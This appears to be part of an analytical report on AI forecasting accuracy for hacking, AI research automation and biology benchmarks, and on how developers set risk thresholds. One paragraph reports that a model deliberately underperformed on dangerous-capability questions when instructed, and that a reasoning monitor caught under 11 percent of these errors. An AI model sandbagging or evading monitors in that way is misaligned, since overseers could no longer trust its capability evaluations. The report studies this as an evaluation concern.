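The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked narrower questions with a fixed deadline. According to Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most came through the site's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the respondents were not a cross-section of experts.

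Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median survey forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised two of the starting scores.

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
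| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python software) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was on hacking, though it was small when measured in months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55 percent on Cybench in late September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored well above 62 percent in late November, so the forecast was one to three months late. Some respondents who explained their answers had assumed that the problems were hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected developers to withhold high scores, because a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny.

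The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users the same question in *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* The latest estimate, 82.6 percent, was almost exactly right, but it came from nine people, and an estimate updated late in the year may reflect published scores more than foresight.

The RE-Bench forecast may have been less accurate than it looks. The score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

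The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65 percent chance for model autonomy. Both ratings rose. Respondents did less well on a question about biology. OpenAI could raise a rating to medium, a level below High in its 2023 framework, while still claiming that the model was incapable of severe harm, so a rise to medium did not by itself mean that an inability claim had lapsed. The questions asked for the probability of a rise by a deadline rather than a date, so the forecasts' error cannot be measured in months.

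Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their forecasts for Cybench were good, but two of them overestimated progress on RE-Bench. The AI Digest's 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January, covers test scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion through the end of the year.

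### What expert panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test it treats as an indicator of AI's ability to improve AI. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent around the time the survey closed on 20 December 2025.

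The five-year error is less damning than it sounds because the test is so small. A commenter on the post points out that it had 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent means five solved. Earlier models had solved one each, all different, for a combined total of three. The score that experts had forecast for 2030 was therefore two problems higher than what the best earlier models had achieved together.

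The panel did little better on METR's time horizon. The best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's forecast nearly eight months before the end of the year.

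The same panel forecast when models would reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Models may already have reached it. METR had expected a model with a 50 percent horizon of 20 hours to have an 80 percent horizon about a quarter as long. If the same ratio holds for the models that reached a 50 percent horizon of a working week in November, their 80 percent horizon is about ten hours, though on a different set of tasks from the one the panel had in mind.

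A question closer to AI research automation cannot be scored yet. METR (2025) and the Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Their answers can be tested only if AI reaches that level by then.

### From a test score to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project forecasts research automation with a model that simulates the whole path to it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Scoring the title as a median forecast would therefore test a prediction they did not make.

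The timeline model published alongside it, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The model uses two methods. The first extends METR's time horizon until it reaches the length judged sufficient for such a system, allowing for faster doublings and help from AI. The second starts from the date when models are expected to saturate RE-Bench and adds time for the skills they still lack. The forecasters then adjust the result for factors the model leaves out. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later gave the model's output as December 2028 and his own median as 2030.

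The successor, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), combines the steps in one simulation. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

1. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an "automated coder" needs. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
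2. The simulation increases effective compute year by year, through more chips and better algorithms. As AI takes over more coding, research on algorithms speeds up and feeds back into the growth.
3. After coding, the main remaining human contribution is research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. The simulation raises AI's research taste with effective compute until it reaches a "superhuman AI researcher". At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI.
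4. Those AI researchers then speed up progress towards systems that outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

OpenAI's November 2026 finding does not resolve any of these milestones. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement requires an excellent engineering assistant, and a company could have one and still need its engineers. The superhuman AI researcher resembles the research-scientist agent in OpenAI's definition of the Critical threshold, which OpenAI says it has not reached.

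The December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier 2025 model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

### The inputs that move the date

The December model used METR's time horizon to set the requirement in step 1, so the result depended on how long a horizon an automated coder needs and whether doublings get faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, cut the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one year and the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four months.

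The forecast date depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Going from 1.5 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings. If every doubling takes four months, starting in April 2026, the trend reaches 2,000 hours in roughly October 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it reaches 2,000 hours in roughly July 2028. These two trends were hard to tell apart with the data available in April 2026.

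METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) mainly criticizes the AI Futures Model for its complexity. That model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one for whether doublings get easier can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which assumption produces the date, though the model can still be wrong. The two models' dates also refer to different milestones, since automating 99 percent of research comes later than automating coding.

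The AI Futures Project largely accepted the point about time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. They gave most weight instead to coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simple version of their method, U − 1 doubles every D months, so

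months until an automated coder = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1)).

U₀ is today's uplift and U* is the uplift at which the company has an automated coder. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were U₀ = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The other rows change one input at a time, using values that the AI Futures Project discusses.

| Input | Value | Automated coder |
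|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | As above | May 2028 |
| Uplift today | 1.04, from METR's second trial with programmers | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today | 4, from Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Uplift required | 32, from the full model | September 2028 |

The forecast date depends much less on the required uplift than it did on the required horizon. The main uncertainty is now today's uplift, for which the lowest and highest estimates give dates more than two and a half years apart. The lowest comes from a trial that METR considers biased downwards, and the highest comes from employees who probably overrate their tools.

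A third version extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each version. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them.

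### Revisions in 2026

Between the start of the year and April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both medians moved slightly earlier again in August. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that events were moving at 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and new data later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. In August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent.

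That grading depends partly on which forecast counts as theirs. METR's 80 percent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve that the project had published by mistake, which was the only one many readers saw.

The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

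They estimated the date in several ways, most of which gave 2027. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. Extending staff's own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. They also kept only simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026, and the median date in these was February 2027. I put little weight on the February date.

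Even in Kokotajlo's simulations, such futures made up less than 4 percent of the runs, so the date comes from the part of the model that its makers had the least reason to trust.

Critics accept more of METR's finding than of the conclusions drawn from it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, and that faster AI research is not evidence of how soon AI will master other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam finds that task horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and Google at 80 percent success. That gap of nearly seven doublings is hard to reconcile with a scenario running five months behind reality.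 However, one comparison measures how long a task AI can finish alone, and the other measures how much AI speeds up people who still do part of the work.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for AI research. If so, a company can reach a threshold defined by speed while its models still fail at long, messy projects.

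### The scores

In the table, a forecast is "late" if the event came before the forecast date and "early" if it came after. The last column compares each question with the thresholds developers use.

| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened | Error | Match with a developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: 62% on Cybench | End of 2025 | Late September to late November 2025 | 1 to 3 months late | None; a test score |
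| AI Digest survey: 1.1 on RE-Bench | End of 2025 | 1.13 with Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 | About 6 weeks late | None; a test score |
| AI Digest survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 80.9% by the end of 2025 | Early by an unknown amount | None; a test score |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 80.9% by the end of 2025 | At least 6 months early | None; a test score |
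| Forecasting Research Institute, public: 80% horizon of 3 hours | End of 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Nearly 8 months late | None; a task length |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts: 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro | End of 2030 | About the end of 2025 | About 60 months late | None; a test score |
| *AI 2027*: AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold | April 2027 | November 2026, inferred from METR's estimate | 5 months late | Close to Anthropic's doubled pace |
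| AI Digest survey: OpenAI's cyber rating rises to medium | During 2025 (60%) | Yes | No date to score | Below High |
| AI Digest survey: OpenAI's autonomy rating rises to medium | During 2025 (65%) | Yes | No date to score | Below High, and a broader category |
| 2025 timeline model: superhuman coder | December 2028 | Unresolved | None yet | Stronger than High |
| Phuong and colleagues: dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2029 | No matching outcome | Cannot be scored | None; the paper's own tests |

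Five of the seven dated errors came from predicting too late a date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same tendency in a wider set of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd traces many of his own errors to early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the faster trend and the slower one, but the faster one continued.

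The table leans toward forecasts that were too late partly because those errors show up first. If a forecast says 2030, an event in 2026 shows it was too late, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2030 has passed. The 60-month error is in the table only because the event came so soon. The AI Digest's five test questions avoid this problem because they shared a deadline that has passed. The median forecast was clearly too low on two, too high on one and about right on two, which is a much weaker lean.

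The evidence at most weakly suggests that cyber forecasts err later than research forecasts. The same respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench and nearly exact on RE-Bench, but the two errors were similar when measured in months, and there was only one question in each domain. The trend-based cyber forecasts were late by a larger margin, but they used an arbitrary task length as the danger threshold.

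The difference may be real, because exploits are easy to check and research ideas usually are not. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster admits to having expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, when they now seemed to be about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, time horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's. A forecaster who applied METR's trend to both domains would therefore tend to predict hacking capabilities too late and research capabilities too early.

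Seven errors are too few to establish any of this. Even if late and early errors were equally likely, at least five of seven would be late 23 percent of the time. That calculation treats the forecasts as independent, but most of the outcomes depended on the same few models, and two forecasts concern the same test. None of the seven forecasts was about when a developer would reach High or Critical, so the record is better evidence of how well people predict test scores than of how well they predict a lapse.

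## Why biology followed a different course

Biology was the first domain in which OpenAI gave up an inability claim. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards, and it treated models as High from that summer. It kept claiming that its models were below High for about seven months longer in hacking and 16 months longer in AI research. The order was different at the Critical level. OpenAI's models reached Critical in cybersecurity in 2026, but the two it released that November were still rated High in biology, EconoTimes reported.

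### Help for novices and help for experts

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between CB-1 and CB-2 capabilities. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

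High in biology therefore demands much less than High in hacking, which mostly requires autonomous work. In mid-2025, models could already explain why an experiment had failed, but they were still poor at carrying out attacks alone. This difference in definitions largely explains why biology reached High first.

OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing. It checks models for both with four written tests. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026.

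| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, partly with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended: errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

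Three of the thresholds are the scores of experts at about the 80th percentile, and the fourth, 80 percent, comes from the experts' most common answers. OpenAI uses the scores in the last column, which are adjusted for refusals, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. Astra passed three of the four tests on those scores. It passed the tacit knowledge test only because the adjustment added 16 questions to its score. If none of those 16 counted in the raw score, Astra answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86 percent, so it would probably have passed if it had answered every question.

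Outside testing by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, produced similar results. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model a score of about 61 percent on the virology questions, compared with 21.6 percent for experts. SecureBio left out questions that the model refused to answer.

In biology, a model can reach Critical by helping an expert, while both routes to Critical in cybersecurity require the model to do the work itself. From the wording alone, one would expect models to reach Critical in biology first, so the definitions do not explain what happened at that level.

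### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's good answers enable novices to do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together simulate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used by researchers to carry genes. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

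The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

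The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

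The researchers had chosen these models partly for their high scores on written tests, including the virology questions and ProtocolQA. The scores carried over poorly to lab work partly because novices often can't spot wrong answers that an expert would catch. Models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and participants with AI requested the correct materials no more often than those without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills such as keeping cells sterile or judging by eye whether they are healthy.

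The trial also tested a forecast by subject experts and superforecasters, who had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At 27 percent, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but four did. The forecasters overestimated how well novices in both groups would do, whereas most of the scored forecasts about hacking and AI research underestimated progress. The ratio they expected between the AI group's success rate and the internet group's, 2.25, is still within the trial's 95 percent interval for the core tasks (0.24 to 2.62).

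That wide interval is the main reason the trial did not restore OpenAI's inability claim. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A developer has to rule out substantial help to novices, and the trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold increase. The models are also more than a year old, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. More practised users might have got more out of the same models. On the other hand, the researchers simplified the DNA assembly, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

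OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion about the High threshold in biology, so it could in principle make the inability claim again. A renewed claim is hard to imagine for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, where Astra built working attacks under expert supervision.

The need for physical work explains why good answers helped novices so little, but it explains less well what has happened at the Critical level, because experts already have the manual skills and usually a laboratory. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A model that can't help with lab work could still save such users weeks of reading and planning.

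### Answers that a computer can check

A computer can usually check immediately whether an exploit works, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and evaluators can repeat a test cheaply. But someone has to make and measure a redesigned protein to find out whether it works.

In one of OpenAI's earlier tests for Critical, models designed DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly. Another AI system scored the designs by predicting how well they would bind. OpenAI retired the test because a better score might only mean that a model had learned to imitate the predictor's mistakes. It now uses four tests that compare a model's predictions with experimental measurements.

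| Test for Critical | What the model predicts | Tentative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a gene-carrying virus's shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | Not given |
| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect its activity | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Which bat coronaviruses enter cells through which mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
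| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | Which mutations appear next as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 | Not given | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of all four thresholds. The score on the last test is the negative log-likelihood of the mutations that occurred. If OpenAI averages the score over mutations and uses natural logarithms, the gap of 3.73 means Astra typically gave the real mutations about a fortieth of the probability that the threshold requires.

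Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as Sol did, but scored slightly lower than Sol on two of the three biology tests that compared them. A general lack of progress cannot explain the biology results, because the same two models took both sets of tests. Refusal training doesn't explain them either, since the helpful-only model did about as well as Astra. The pattern is what one would expect if models improve fastest where a computer can check their work. But OpenAI may also have put more effort into training its models for software, which has a larger market.

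General models can do well in parts of biology where measurements are available. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that designed proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Binding is much easier to measure than whether a new pathogen would spread, which nobody should test by experiment.

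### How much the failed tests prove

OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says the thresholds are difficult to set and expects to change both the thresholds and the methods. Only the co-evolution threshold also uses a baseline calculated from experimental data. For the packaging test, OpenAI used a preliminary figure based on expert guidance. A score of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 is therefore weak evidence of a safe margin, though the other three gaps are wider.

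All four tests measure prediction. None requires a model to come up with a dangerous idea or to take a design through the whole engineering cycle, which is one of the two routes to Critical. OpenAI argues that predicting the effect of single changes to a well-studied protein is easier than open-ended design, so a model that does it badly probably has limited Critical capabilities. This is reasonable if a designer needs the model for such predictions, but less convincing if an expert can get them from a specialised program and use the general model for everything else.

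OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could come up with ideas for new threats. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to elicit them from a helpful-only version and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios (OpenAI, quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). OpenAI had asked them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might, which is weak elicitation for a threshold that concerns help to experts. OpenAI did not publish the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas, so outsiders can't check them.

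Low scores are also weaker evidence if a model can sandbag, or score low on purpose, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to underperform and evade detection. On questions about dangerous capabilities, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. Nothing indicates that Astra sandbagged on the biology tests without being told to. But the possibility matters more in biology, where low scores are most of the case for a rating below Critical, than in cybersecurity, where OpenAI no longer relies on them.

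Anthropic tests the expert threshold differently, by giving teams a demanding assignment and access to the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic judged in November to be below CB-2. One assignment was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths, and participants had 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

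The quality of the plans did not keep pace with the time saved, and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but cited work that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of minor variations. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it, and doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic had held its September judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

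### Precaution and the size of the worst outcome

A developer cannot find out whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon by letting novices try. Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks in the laboratory on the nearest safe substitute and published the results about six months later. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's trial on a real browser produced a result within two days. Because testing in biology is slow and dangerous, a cautious developer has reason to give up an inability claim before it has direct evidence.

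Precaution played a large part at the High threshold. In September 2026, more than a year after the first lapse, OpenAI still wrote that it was treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution. By November it wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol "meet" the threshold, although Mowshowitz noted that scores on the High-level tests had slipped slightly. The firmer wording evidently did not come from better scores. But OpenAI's first lapse in hacking was also precautionary, so precaution is not unique to biology. The difference was that tests could confirm a suspicion more quickly in hacking.

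The worst outcome in biology, a pandemic, could also be far worse than most cyberattacks. A developer that weighs costs would treat a model as dangerous when

p × L > C, or p > C/L,

where p is the probability that the model has the capability, L is the loss that could follow, and C is the cost of the safeguards. If L is 100 times larger in biology and the other terms are the same, the developer should act at a hundredth of the probability. Anthropic's policy fits this reasoning, since it has formal thresholds for biological weapons but none for hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on the generally available version, and an application process for biomedical researchers who want the other one.

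Both explanations fail at Critical, the upper threshold. If slow tests and terrible outcomes were decisive, OpenAI should have said that it could not rule out Critical in biology before it said so for hacking. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve the Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't". That degree of doubt had been enough to end the inability claim for High in 2025. A Critical rating has greater consequences for OpenAI because of its halt rule, but that rule applies equally to hacking. The most likely reason for the difference is that in August 2026 OpenAI had test results on hacking that it could not explain away, while in biology it had low scores on tests of uncertain value.

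### Why there is no biological time horizon

Forecasters can estimate, though poorly, when inability claims about hacking will lapse, because they have hundreds of tasks with human completion times and a score for each model. For biology, SecureBio plots models' scores on the virology questions against their release dates. But models have already reached nearly three times the expert baseline on that test, so extending the trend line doesn't show when they will help an expert do something new.

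Human time is also a poor measure of difficulty in a laboratory. In the trial's cell task, participants had to grow cells and divide them three times in a row. Experts and beginners alike have to wait for cells to grow. A task can therefore take two weeks because it is hard or because something grows slowly, and its length is a useful guide to what a model can do only in the first case.

Repeating the trial for each new model would give a real trend in uplift, but it would be very expensive. About 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. By the time the trial finished, developers would have released newer models.

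The tests for Critical give no usable date either. The SHP2 score rose from 0.30 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to 0.40 with Astra 56 days later. Two more steps of that size would reach the threshold of 0.60 in late December. Scores on the packaging and coronavirus tests fell slightly between the same two models, so a line through them never reaches the threshold. By November, Mowshowitz saw only small net progress on the Critical-level tests with the GPT-6.2 models.

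Anthropic's estimates of time saved most resemble a time horizon. They rose from 8.4 to 15 working days between two models, which is 0.8 of a doubling. But they are graders' guesses about reports that people wrote with a model's help, not measured times for work the model did alone. The feasibility scores also show that saving more time doesn't necessarily produce a workable plan. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons during 2026, so even a good trend could not have been projected to a fixed threshold.

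### What could bring the date forward

Automated laboratories could weaken two of the causes, because a model that runs its own experiments doesn't need a skilled person to do the lab work and can learn from its own measurements. OpenAI has begun to test for this ability. Turner quotes its description of a simulation by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, a task that would take several weeks in a laboratory. The model designed the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples and had to recover from mistakes, with no human steering once a run had begun. OpenAI has no threshold for this test yet, and real equipment fails in ways that a simulation may not include. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so progress on this test would bring models closer to Critical much sooner than it would help a novice working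 alone.

As in AI research, the slowest part of the work limits the gain from automation. Suppose one round of an experiment takes two days to design and 14 days to carry out. Making the design instantaneous would shorten the round from 16 days to 14, while halving the laboratory work would shorten it to nine. Better prediction could save more time than either by reducing the number of rounds. If a model helped researchers find a variant in two rounds instead of ten, the project would take a fifth of the time, even without robots. This is why OpenAI uses prediction tests as a warning sign, and why the protein-design results matter even though the proteins were harmless.

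Models could become more helpful to novices without any advance in biology. Hong and colleagues suggest that guided prompting or augmented reality, which can show a technique instead of describing it, might make models more useful to beginners. They also point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, the kind of error that held back their participants in DNA assembly. Models may also get better at interpreting messy results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, because benchmarks that use images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Testing several generations of models on these tasks could provide the kind of trend that biology lacks, but only for interpreting experiments, not for carrying them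 out.
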